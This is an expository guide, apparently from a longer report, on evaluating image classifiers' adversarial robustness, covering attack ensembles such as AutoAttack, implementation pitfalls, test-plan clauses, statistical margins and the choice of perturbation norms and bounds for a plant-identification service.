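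For 48 of 49 classifiers with fixed outputs, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The gap exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. AutoAttack used the same settings throughout, so a researcher can't weaken the test by tuning it badly, and two papers that use it on the same images at the same bound report comparable figures. RobustBench, the public ranking introduced earlier, adopted it for this reason. Its leaderboard also lists the best known accuracy beside AutoAttack's result, because other attacks sometimes find more adversarial examples, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, call it a "minimal test".

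Three of AutoAttack's four components need the model's gradients, so a tester without the model can run only Square Attack directly on a deployed service, and only if the service returns scores. An adversarially trained ImageNet classifier still labeled 46.8% of images correctly under Square Attack alone at 4/255, but only 27.6% under all four components. A black-box tester with the same 5,000 queries would have overstated that classifier's robust accuracy by at least 19 points.

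The tester can run the other components on a substitute and submit the resulting images, but the components are then ordinary transfer attacks, and their results with full access no longer show how strong they are. FAB is particularly unsuitable because it stops on or very near the substitute's boundary. Croce and Hein left it out of their tests of randomised classifiers because even a small variation in the classifier would probably undo the misclassification.

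### One attack in several software libraries

Even a well-chosen attack can fail because of how it is implemented. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, limiting each attack to a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

Their optimality score measures how close an attack comes to the best result that any of the implementations achieved. For each image, they recorded the smallest perturbation that each attack found, and took the smallest of these over all the attacks as the best known. They then plotted robust accuracy against the bound for the attack and for the best known results. If $\rho$ is clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the bound at which the best known results reach zero accuracy, and $A$ is the area under a curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, the score is

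$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

Suppose the best known perturbations for two correctly labelled images are 2/255 and 4/255, and an attack finds 3/255 and 4/255. In units of 1/255, the rectangle $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ has an area of 4, and the area under the curve is 3.5 for the attack and 3 for the best known results. The score is (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 3), or 50%. An attack scores 100% only if it matches the best known result on every image.

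The $L_1$ version of APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and 26% in a library called ART. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to a single default setting, the number of random starting points, which was five in ART and one in the original code. The benchmark limited the number of passes and searched for the smallest successful bound, so ART's version ran out of passes before it reached the smaller bounds. In a test at one fixed bound with no limit on passes, the extra starts would probably have done no harm. The score therefore depends partly on the benchmark's rules, but testing a service that has a query limit can produce the same effect.

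An attack's original code can be weaker than a reimplementation. On ImageNet with an $L_\infty$ bound, the original APGD scored 39.1% and AdvLib's version scored 97%. AdvLib used the DLR loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns against using off-the-shelf implementations in regulatory settings without thorough validation. A test plan that lists APGD therefore also needs to give the library, version, loss and number of starts.

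Nearly all the attacks that did best rescaled the gradient so that its length didn't determine the step size, and none of the top-ranked ones kept a fixed step size. No attack scored 100% across all the classifiers, so even the best one missed smaller perturbations that others found.

### Building a set of attacks

If every attack misses something, the tester needs attacks that miss different things. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, a preprint from July, choose such sets with a simple procedure. They start from seven minimum-norm attacks, some of them with extra random starts and with runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong labels. They first run everything on 17 classifiers and record the smallest perturbation found after every ten passes. Then they build the set:

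1. Start with no attacks.
2. For every attack, work out how much the set's average optimality score would rise if that attack received more passes.
3. Divide each gain by the number of extra passes, and make the change with the highest ratio.
4. Repeat until the set has used its total allowance of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image, or until nothing improves the score.

If 400 passes for one attack would raise the score by 20 points and 200 passes for another would raise it by 12, the procedure chooses the second attack. It then recalculates every gain, because the first attack may now add much less than 20 points.

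Scionis and colleagues compared the sets with AutoAttack on 13 classifiers that were not used to choose the sets. The table shows how many times the 12,000-pass set did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Over the whole robustness curve | At RobustBench's usual bound, or AutoAttack's default for $L_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| $L_2$ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| $L_\infty$ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

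The last column matters most for a test with an agreed bound. In the $L_2$ norm, the new sets lowered measured robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. In the $L_\infty$ norm, AutoAttack lowered it by an average of 0.2 points more than the new sets, or two images in a test of 1,000. AutoAttack also used fewer passes, at most about 6,700 per image, because it stops attacking an image once it succeeds. The whole-curve comparison is less direct because Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve from results at ten bounds. A laboratory with full access has reason to replace AutoAttack if it uses an $L_2$ bound, but little reason if it uses an $L_\infty$ bound.

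These sets contain only gradient-based attacks that need the model, so a laboratory can't run them on a closed service. It can still borrow the procedure to choose transfer attacks. Suppose three attacks have these results on 100 images and a model that the laboratory holds back for checking:

| Attack | Images broken | Also broken by attack A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | |
| B | 55 | 50 |
| C | 30 | 10 |

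On its own, attack B is stronger than C, but A and B together break 65 images, while A and C together break 80. If the plan allows two attacks, the laboratory should propose A and C.

### Attacks designed for the defence

A more serious weakness of a fixed list is that the service may have a defence that happens to stop every attack on it. Testers design an adaptive attack to get past a particular defence. Croce and Hein count a 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues among those that used stronger or adapted attacks to break most of the defences proposed up to then.

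Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading machine learning conferences, even though the developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy would have worked on every defence. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning for each defence, which suggests that no standard list of attacks can replace a skilled tester.

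Attacks need to be adapted to randomised classifiers, which add a random element to their calculation. The same image can receive different labels on different requests, and a gradient from one calculation is an unreliable guide for the attack. Croce and Hein used a remedy from Athalye and colleagues, averaging 20 gradients at each step. They measured a robust accuracy of 26.3% on one randomised classifier, for which the original paper had reported 52.8%.

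They adapted Square Attack to randomness in a similar way, keeping a change only if it helped on average over 20 requests. On a real service with a limit of 3,000 requests, this would allow only 150 proposed changes per image, so a provider could make the service look more robust just by adding randomness. A fair test with the adapted attack might need a higher limit.

A provider may also smooth or recompress each photograph before classifying it, which can remove part of a perturbation. The laboratory could put the same step into its substitute models so that the attack finds perturbations that survive it, but only if it knows or suspects that the step exists. When the parties sign the plan, the laboratory has usually seen little of how the service behaves. The provider has already seen the list of attacks by then and could train the classifier to resist those in particular.

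### A clause that lets the tester add attacks

The park authority's plan allows changes only in writing, which would give the provider a chance to refuse any new attack. The parties can avoid this by agreeing beforehand on how the laboratory may extend the list. For example:

> The laboratory may run attacks that are not on the agreed list, including ones it designs for this service. Every added attack uses the same images, norm, bound, rule for correct answers, access to the service and limit of 3,000 requests per image as the attacks on the list. Together, the added attacks may use up to 800,000 requests. The laboratory tells the authority and the provider within two working days which attacks it has added and why. The report gives the worst-case result with and without the added attacks, and describes each added attack in enough detail for others to repeat it.

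If the bound and the test images are fixed, an added attack can only bring the measured worst-case accuracy closer to the true robust accuracy on those images. Each new error comes with an image within the agreed bound that the provider can check. Letting the tester add attacks would be dangerous if the tester could also change the bound or the images. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an adaptive attack that fooled certified defences by going outside the bound they had certified. The clause would exclude an attack that went outside the agreed bound in this way.

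If the service's answers to the same image vary randomly, each additional attack also adds a chance of an accidental error. The laboratory should then resubmit each image that fools the classifier several times and count the attack as successful only if most of the answers are wrong.

A provider might object that its rivals faced fewer attacks, so the report needs both the result for the agreed list and the result with the added attacks. Buyers can use the first to compare services tested against the same list, and the second to judge this service. The first also satisfies IEEE's requirement that the parties agree on the attacks, even if that requirement is read strictly to mean that the plan must name every attack.

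The plan allows 61 million requests. The two query attacks can use 60 million, and the transfer attacks, corruptions and original images need about 190,000, which leaves the 800,000. That is enough for a new transfer attack on all 10,000 photographs with three substitutes, which takes 30,000 requests, or for a new query attack on about 270 photographs. The laboratory should draw these 270 at random from the photographs that survived every earlier attack, since only they can change the worst case. If 50% of all the photographs had survived and the new attack broke 54 of the 270, or 20%, the estimated worst case would fall to 40%.

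### Checks that expose a broken attack

A provider has no incentive to question a failed attack, so the plan should require the laboratory to show that each attack works. The laboratory can run most of the checks on its own models, without sending requests to the service.

The most basic check is to keep raising the bound. At an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.5, an attack can turn any photograph plain grey, so it should succeed on almost every image. If the success rate levels off far below 100%, the attack is faulty. Cinà and colleagues applied this check to every implementation by removing the bound altogether. The best implementations succeeded on all the images, but one library's version of an attack called BB succeeded on only 38% in the $L_2$ norm.

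A transfer attack's success rate on the service doesn't have to reach 100%, but it should rise with the bound. If it rises on the substitute but stays flat on the service, the perturbations aren't transferring, or the service may be removing them. About 100 photographs from outside the test set are enough for this check. Using separate photographs also prevents anyone from choosing the bound after seeing how the test images respond.

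| Check on the laboratory's own models | Expected result | Likely cause if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Attack an ordinary classifier at the agreed bound | Almost every image breaks | Wrong image scaling or settings |
| Compare many steps with a single step on the same model | Many steps break more images | Badly chosen step size |
| Count the zeros in the gradient | Few | Very large raw scores or a defence that hides gradients |
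| Compare gradient attacks with Square Attack on the same model | Gradient attacks do at least as well | Misleading gradients |
| Run a second implementation | Similar results | A coding error or different defaults |
| Reload each saved image, then measure its norm and classify it again | Within the bound and still misclassified | Rounding, compression or a saving error |

Two classifiers that Croce and Hein tested illustrate the third and fourth checks. The one that still classified 79.7% of images correctly under the cross-entropy attack had a gradient of zero almost everywhere. On Xiao's classifier, Square Attack caused more misclassifications than any of the gradient attacks, so a tester who used only gradient attacks would have reported a robust accuracy that was far too high.

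Cinà and colleagues found that many attack implementations return the last image they tried instead of the best one. If an attack crosses the decision boundary at step 40 and crosses back by step 100, the tester records a failure even though the attack had succeeded. The laboratory can prevent this by saving the best adversarial image as the attack runs.

Some faults are easy to notice because they crash the attack. Cinà and colleagues found an implementation that crashed whenever a label was numbered one higher than the software expected. The plan should say that images lost to a crash don't count as robust, and that the laboratory must repair or replace the attack.

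### How many images the test needs

IEEE recommends its minimum of 10,000 images "to gain statistical significance", without showing the calculation. If the test images are a random sample, the 95% margin of error for a measured share $r$ of $M$ images is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{M}}$$

With 10,000 images, this gives a margin of about one point at a share of 50%, where the margin is widest. It falls to 0.8 points at 80% and 0.4 at 95%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

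The formula assumes that the images are independent, and photographs of plants may not be. Suppose the park authority's 10,000 photographs show 500 plants, with 20 pictures of each. If an attack succeeds on one picture of a plant, it is more likely to succeed on the others too. With a correlation of 0.5 between pictures of the same plant, the 10,000 photographs carry about as much information as 950 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from one percentage point to about three. Photographing more plants would reduce the margin more than taking more pictures of each.

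A large test set can also contain too few photographs of a particular species. If the 10,000 photographs cover 100 species equally, each species has 100, and the margin of error for any one of them is up to ten percentage points. An authority that worries mainly about foxglove should set a minimum number of foxglove photographs.

Comparing two services takes fewer images if both receive the same ones. Suppose service A withstands every attack on 52% of 10,000 photographs and service B on 50% of the same photographs. If A alone withstood the attacks on 400 photographs and B alone on 200, with the same outcome for both on the rest, the margin of error for the difference is about half a point, and A's two-point lead is well outside it. The separate percentages each have a margin of about one point, which would make the same lead look doubtful. The report has to give results for each image so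 that readers can calculate the margin for the difference.

If the attacks fail the checks above, the laboratory should spend its remaining time on repairing them before it adds photographs.

### A short list for each type of access

The parties can choose a short list of attacks for each type of access that *Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025) distinguishes. The evidence is strongest for full access, where AutoAttack and AttackBench have compared attacks on many models. AttackBench doesn't yet cover attacks that work without gradients, so the choices for closed services rest on smaller and less uniform comparisons.

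The lists below are for tests with an $L_\infty$ bound, a worst-case result and a clause that lets the tester add attacks. The park authority's laboratory sees scores for the top five labels, so it would start from the third row.

| What the tester has | Attacks to run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The complete model | AutoAttack, and at least one attack adapted to any known defence | AutoAttack is the usual minimum, but a defence may stop all four components |
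| Partial knowledge, such as the architecture and image processing | Momentum attacks with transformed copies on substitutes that match what is known, and a query attack if the service allows it | A closer substitute usually gives a stronger transfer attack |
| Labels with scores | Square Attack, a momentum attack with transformed copies on at least three substitutes, and HopSkipJump on a subset | Square Attack needs relatively few queries, and HopSkipJump still works if the scores are rounded or misleading |
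| Labels only | The $L_\infty$ version of HopSkipJump or a newer label-only attack, and the same transfer attack | Square Attack can't run without scores |
| One submission per altered image, with no feedback during the attack | Two different attacks with transformed copies on several substitutes, including a transformer, with FGSM and random noise for comparison | The result depends entirely on transfer, so the tester needs varied substitutes and a baseline |

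## What each norm permits and how large the bound should be

The park authority's plan limits perturbations to 4/255 in the $L_\infty$ norm, and the parties need a reason for both the norm and the number. The norm determines what kind of alteration the attacker may make, such as a faint change to the whole photograph or a strong change to a few pixels, and the number limits its size.

### What an attacker can do under each norm

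An $L_\infty$ bound limits the change to each value separately, so attacks in this norm tend to change almost the whole image slightly. With an $L_0$ bound of 20, the attacker can turn 20 values from black to white but can't change a 21st at all. $L_1$ and $L_2$ bounds limit the overall size of the change, which the attacker can spread across many values or concentrate in a few.

The table shows how many of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour image the attacker can change by a given number of steps. The $L_2$ bound of 0.5 is usual for images of this size, the $L_1$ bound of 4 comes from the study by Shirian and colleagues, and the $L_0$ bound is only an example.

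| Bound | By 2 steps | By 8 steps | By 32 steps | By 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 0 | 0 |
| $L_2$, 0.5 | 3,072 | 254 | 15 | 0 |
| $L_1$, 4 | 510 | 127 | 31 | 7 |
| $L_0$, 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Changing $k$ values by $d$ steps each gives an $L_2$ norm of $d\sqrt{k}/255$ and an $L_1$ norm of $dk/255$. If the attacker halves the size of each change, an $L_2$ bound allows four times as many changes and an $L_1$ bound only twice as many. An $L_2$ bound of 0.5 lets the attacker change every value by 2.3 steps, or a single value by half the full range. With an $L_1$ bound of 4, spreading the change evenly would change each value by only a third of a step, which an 8-bit file can't store, so the attacker has to leave most values unchanged.

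None of these norms depends on where the changed values lie. Changing 20 scattered pixels gives the same $L_0$ norm as changing a four-by-five block. Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the $L_\infty$ norm is the same for a change to one corner pixel and an equal change to the whole image. The plan also has to specify whether an $L_0$ bound counts pixels or values, because changing 20 pixels of a colour image can change 60 values.

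### Converting a bound from one norm to another

For an image with $n$ values, two inequalities connect the norms:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \lVert\delta\rVert_1 \le \sqrt{n}\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

A perturbation reaches the upper limits when it changes every value by the same amount. For the two customary $L_\infty$ bounds, these limits are:

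| Image | Values | $L_\infty$ bound | Largest $L_2$ norm | Largest $L_1$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 96 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 | 2,361 |

On the smaller image, an $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255 permits perturbations more than three times as long as the customary $L_2$ bound does. The $L_\infty$ test is not always the harder one, though, because the $L_2$ bound permits a change of 127 steps in one value, which the $L_\infty$ bound forbids. Each test includes images that the other leaves out, so a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other.

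Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, object to comparing an $L_\infty$ bound of $\varepsilon$ with an $L_2$ bound of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. The second set contains the whole of the first and is vastly larger, so it is bound to contain more images that belong to another class. They propose choosing the $L_2$ bound that gives both sets the same volume. For large $n$, that bound is

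$$\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi e}} \approx 0.48\,\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

If the two sets of allowed perturbations have equal volume, an $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255 on a 32 by 32 image corresponds to an $L_2$ bound of 0.84, and 4/255 on a 224 by 224 image corresponds to 2.9. Matching volumes makes the comparison fairer, but the two tests may still not be equally hard, because adversarial examples can fill very different shares of the two sets.

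Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the best norm depends on the images. They favour $L_\infty$ for handwritten digits because these are almost entirely black and white, so a small limit on each pixel stops an attacker from erasing or adding a full stroke. Their counterexample is a set of sports ball pictures with light grey markings on white. No pixel differs by more than 0.11 between a basketball and a football, so an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.11 lets the attacker replace one with the other. The $L_2$ bound of equal volume prevents this. Plant species that differ only in pale markings could raise the same problem, although at a bound of 4/255 the markings would have to be no more than four intensity levels lighter or darker than the leaf.

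### How much $L_1$ attacks depend on strong changes

An $L_1$ bound permits strong changes in a few places, so $L_1$ attacks could succeed mainly because of those changes. Shirian and colleagues tested this by adding a cap on the change to any single value. They ran three attacks on six standard classifiers, with an $L_1$ bound of 4 for small images and 20 for ImageNet. For each of the 18 combinations, they tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and looked for the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate.

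A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18 cases, and in two of them 2/255 was enough. One attack, the $L_1$ version of APGD, fooled ResNet-50 on 89% of ImageNet photographs without a cap and on 85% with a cap of 4/255. With the cap, the attack spread its changes over more values. Shirian and colleagues measured this spread by the effective support, $\lVert\delta\rVert_1^2 / \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2$, which is roughly the number of values that carry most of the change. For the earlier perturbation (8, −4, 0, 1)/255, it is 13²/9² ≈ 2.1, although three values changed. They compared capped and uncapped perturbations with about the same $L_1$ norm on ResNet-50. The median effective support was 1,770 with the cap and 215 without it, and the median largest change was 4 steps with the cap and about 117 without it.

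The cap has to apply throughout the attack's search. In one test on small images, APGD succeeded on 92% of them when the cap was enforced at every step, but on only 47% when it ran without a cap and the finished perturbation was clipped to 16/255. For a second attack, the figures were 92% and 4%. A laboratory that changes the bound after an attack has finished and just clips the perturbations to fit can therefore badly overstate a classifier's robustness.

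Every perturbation that satisfies a cap of 4/255 also satisfies an $L_\infty$ bound of 4/255, so for a standard classifier, an $L_\infty$ test covers most of what these $L_1$ attacks can do. But on both classifiers that had been adversarially trained in the $L_\infty$ norm, one for small images and one for ImageNet, APGD lost more than 5% of its successes even under the loosest cap. Training against small pixel changes had apparently left these classifiers vulnerable mainly to larger ones. Buyers therefore have reason to ask for an additional $L_1$ test when a provider advertises $L_\infty$ robustness.

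Uncapped attacks can also miss perturbations that capped attacks find. APGD fooled ViT-B/16, a transformer, on 63.5% of photographs without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search missed some that work, and 63.5% understates how often the attack could have succeeded.

### Where the customary values came from

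Goodfellow and colleagues chose the $L_\infty$ norm in 2014 because of the limited precision of digital images. An 8-bit file can't record a difference smaller than 1/255, so a classifier shouldn't respond to one. Tanay and Griffin call the choice of norm "reasonable but arbitrary". The argument supports only very small bounds, but Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, about 64 times 1/255, on handwritten digits. Fawzi and colleagues explain that digits tolerate larger changes because their pixels are almost all black or white. At a bound of 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so a program can still tell them apart.

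The value of 0.3 became established with a defence by Madry and colleagues, which was designed for perturbations up to that size. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the best defence available for digits at the time. The usual justification for 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the one behind RobustBench, is that perturbations this small should not change the correct label. This justifies an upper limit but doesn't explain why it should be 8/255 rather than 6/255 or 10/255.

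Transfer studies such as the 2026 comparison of over a hundred attacks use 16/255, probably because at 4/255 many attacks on hidden models would fail too often to compare. Someone testing a service may therefore use the larger bound only because the attacks available to them are weaker.

Customary values also vary between papers. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) lists 0.1 as typical for digits and 0.005, slightly more than one 8-bit intensity step, for a subset of ImageNet.

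Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, write that small-norm perturbations were meant as a toy problem in the 2014 paper. The problem was attractive because, if every image within the bound keeps the original's label, a program can score millions of altered images without anyone labeling them. Researchers hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. A customary bound still lets a buyer compare the result with published ones, but it does not reflect the service's images or attackers.

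### The distance between images of different classes

The distance between classes gives one upper limit on the bound. If a foxglove photograph and a comfrey photograph are $D$ apart and the bound exceeds $D/2$, some altered images lie within the bound of both. Any label the classifier gives such an image is wrong for at least one of the originals. Perfect robust accuracy is then impossible, and part of the measured error is due to the bound.

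The conflict disappears when the bound is below half the smallest distance between images of different classes. Yang and colleagues prove that if every such pair is at least $2r$ apart, some classifier has perfect robust accuracy at a bound of $r$. The proof uses a classifier that assigns an image to the class with the nearest member. An original image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. Moving it by at most $r$ leaves it within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from the others, so its own class is still at least as close as any other.

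The smallest $L_\infty$ distance between training images of different classes was measured in each of four datasets. The last column gives half of that distance in steps.

| Collection | Typical bound in their list | Smallest distance | Half the distance, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 27 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 12 |
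| Subset of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 23 |

The values for house numbers leave out a duplicate with conflicting labels, and those for the ImageNet subset leave out three pairs of duplicates. Such pairs have a distance of zero, so including them would make any bound seem too large. A laboratory that runs this check on its own photographs will also find labelling errors.

All the customary bounds pass the check, including 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. But the check is easy to pass, because the $L_\infty$ distance between two photographs is the largest difference at any single point, and two unrelated photographs almost always differ strongly somewhere. The check also considers only the images in the collection, as *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out. An altered foxglove photograph may look like comfrey to a botanist even if no comfrey photograph in the collection is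 close to it.

Fawzi and colleagues derive a lower value from the same idea. They average the $L_2$ distances from each training image to the nearest image of the other class and set the bound at a tenth of that average. The method adapts to the images, but the choice of a tenth is as arbitrary as the choice of eight steps.

### The point at which the correct label changes

People can check whether an altered image still fits its label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) did this for handwritten digits. They reversed the usual attack by trying to change what people saw while staying within the bound. For each digit, a program searched the training images for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it. One of the researchers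 also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Digits whose label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| $L_0$, about 26 pixels on average | 55% |
| $L_\infty$ 0.3, by program | 21% |
| $L_\infty$ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
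| $L_\infty$ 0.4, by program | 37% |
| $L_\infty$ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At the customary bound of 0.3, at least a quarter of the digits could be changed into different digits. A program that thresholds pixels at 0.5 may be unaffected, but people notice the faint new strokes and read a different digit.

A bound this large also rewards classifiers for ignoring meaningful differences between images. One defence came with a mathematical proof that its accuracy on digits was at least 87% at a bound of 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by program at that bound, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with the people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the classifier achieved its score partly by ignoring differences that matter. Tramèr and colleagues found that classifiers trained with larger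 bounds agreed with people less often on such images. If a contract rewards robustness at an excessive bound, a provider could train a plant classifier to overlook the features that separate foxglove from comfrey.

Photographs need smaller bounds than digits. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which $L_\infty$ noise of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images. They also cite a pattern of 16/255 that made a photograph of a cat resemble a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. They themselves replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an $L_2$ distance of 19, while random noise of the same $L_2$ size, spread over the whole photograph, left the goldfinch recognizable. Any $L_2$ bound that allows this noise therefore also allows an attacker to replace the bird, and smaller objects can be replaced within an even smaller bound.

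Even a bound of 8/255 may be too large for the smallest photographs. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, the best result known at the time. They showed people altered images that had fooled it and estimated that about 10% of all the attacked images no longer fitted their original label, so people would score only about 90% on the same test. If the estimate is right, up to 10 of the classifier's 26 percentage points of error come from images whose original label no longer fits.

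The study of human labels was small, so 10% is a rough figure. Bartoldson and colleagues found a similar limit in a separate calculation. They trained classifiers of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the trend, which levelled off at about 90%. According to work they cite, attacks more often produce images that also mislead people when they have to fool a robust classifier. A bound that is harmless in tests of ordinary classifiers can therefore become too large as classifiers improve.

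Tramèr and colleagues show that constructing a distance measure that avoids this problem is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If a measure always placed images with the same correct label closer together than images with different ones, a program could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled one. Every practical norm either excludes some harmless alterations or includes some that change the label, and the bound determines how much of each error the test accepts.

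### What a real attacker needs

Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether attackers have any reason to keep changes small. They sorted attackers by what an altered image must preserve and looked for realistic examples of each kind.

| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The image can't be told apart from the original | None that they found convincing |
| The content of a given image | A pirated boxing match, cropped or re-filmed to escape a copyright filter |
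| A normal appearance | A disguise that fools a face recognition camera without alarming the guards |
| A certain kind of content | An advertisement in an image, made to pass a spam filter |
| Nothing | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Viewers of a pirated match don't mind an obvious border around the picture. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. In many of these cases, a subtler change would help the attacker, for example by delaying discovery, but a visible one would still work.

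Attackers may not need to alter an image. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. If a plant service labels 95% of foxglove photographs correctly, a prankster with 20 of them can expect to find one that it mislabels. Many defences against small perturbations lower clean accuracy, which makes this attack easier.

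They also tried large changes on the digit defence designed for a bound of 0.3. In one attack, they altered the background freely but left the digit and its immediate surroundings unchanged, and the defence failed on every image. In another, they drew a line at a random angle across the digit, and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error. Raising the bound would not make these attacks part of a valid test, because the changes were so large in every norm that a bound wide enough to include them would also include digits of other classes.

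Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers have more freedom than an $L_p$ bound gives them, but defend small-norm robustness as a minimal requirement. An attacker who may make any change that preserves the content may also make a tiny one. So a service that fails on half of its images at 4/255 must fail on at least half against the freer attacker, provided the tiny changes don't change the correct labels. A good result at a small bound, however, leaves most of the freer attacker's options untested.

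Mangal and colleagues also argue that robustness to small-norm changes helps against other alterations, and they cite studies in which it did. They say researchers can also adapt the methods, for instance by bounding the angle of a rotation instead of the change to each pixel. Five years earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had concluded that the best solutions did not carry over to other kinds of attack. Their background experiment supports that conclusion for digits, and the results for adversarially trained classifiers in the study of capped attacks suggest that protection may carry over poorly even from one norm to another. A buyer worried about stickers, borders or drawn lines should ask for tests of those alterations rather than rely on an $L_p$ result.

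The disagreement also affects how much clean accuracy a buyer should give up for robustness. If a share $p$ of the images come from attackers who stay within the bound, a service's overall accuracy is

$$(1 - p) \times \text{clean accuracy} + p \times \text{robust accuracy}$$

Suppose service A has 90% clean and 30% robust accuracy, and service B has 84% and 50%. Service B has higher overall accuracy only if attackers send more than 23% of the images. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one robust model was preferable to an ordinary one when attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. For a park, even 7% seems high, but this kind of comparison counts all errors equally. If mistaking foxglove for comfrey does far more harm than mislabelling a grass, robustness on the poisonous species matters more than the comparison suggests.

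### Where to measure the perturbation

The norm of a perturbation can change between the attack software and the classifier, so a bound is well defined only if the test plan names the stage at which it applies. The attack software computes the new pixel values as decimals, and the laboratory rounds them to 8 bits and saves a file. The service then decodes the file, usually resizes it, and sometimes crops or recompresses it.

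The best place to measure the perturbation is in the file that the laboratory sends, because the attacker's control ends there. Anyone who has the original and altered files can also recompute the norm. Measuring at the classifier's input would require information that only the provider has, and measuring inside the attack software ignores the effects of rounding.

The effects of rounding depend on the norm. Rounding never pushes an image outside an $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255, as explained earlier, but it can increase a perturbation's $L_2$ norm. If rounding moved every value in a 32 by 32 colour image half a step (the maximum) further from the original, the $L_2$ norm could grow by up to 0.11, more than a fifth of the customary bound of 0.5. Growth that large is very unlikely, but an attack that stops exactly at the bound can easily end up slightly over it after rounding. Under an $L_1$ bound,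 the more common problem is that rounding erases changes smaller than half a step.

If a service accepts only JPEG files, the laboratory should save the original and altered images with the same JPEG settings, decode both and measure the norm of the difference between them. Comparing the altered JPEG with an uncompressed original would count compression error as part of the perturbation. If the norm exceeds the bound, the laboratory has to reduce the perturbation and save the image again, or count the attack as a failure.

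Resizing matters most for the $L_2$ norm. A change of 4/255 in every value has an $L_2$ norm of 27.8 on a 1024 by 1024 colour image. After the service shrinks the image to 224 by 224, each value still differs by 4/255, but the norm is 6.1. On a 12-megapixel phone photograph, the same change has a norm of about 94. An $L_2$ bound must therefore grow with the side length to permit the same change per value. A bound of 0.5 at 32 by 32 corresponds to 3.5 at 224 by 224 and to 16 at 1024 by 1024.

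Tanay and Griffin demonstrated this scaling with a linear classifier that separates handwritten threes from sevens. To make it mislabel 99% of the digits, they needed a perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of 4.6 at 28 by 28 pixels and 31 at 200 by 200, and the altered digits looked equally distorted at both sizes. The larger images were no easier to attack, although Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation can give the impression that they would be. The attacker's effect on the score grows with the number of pixel values, but Tanay and Griffin point out that the original score grows in the same proportion.

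To allow the same average change per value, an $L_1$ bound has to grow with the number of values, and so with the square of the side length. The bounds that Shirian and colleagues used don't grow that much. A bound of 4 on small images allows an average of 0.33 steps per value, while a bound of 20 on ImageNet allows only 0.03. Success rates at the two bounds therefore give little evidence about which set of images is easier to attack.

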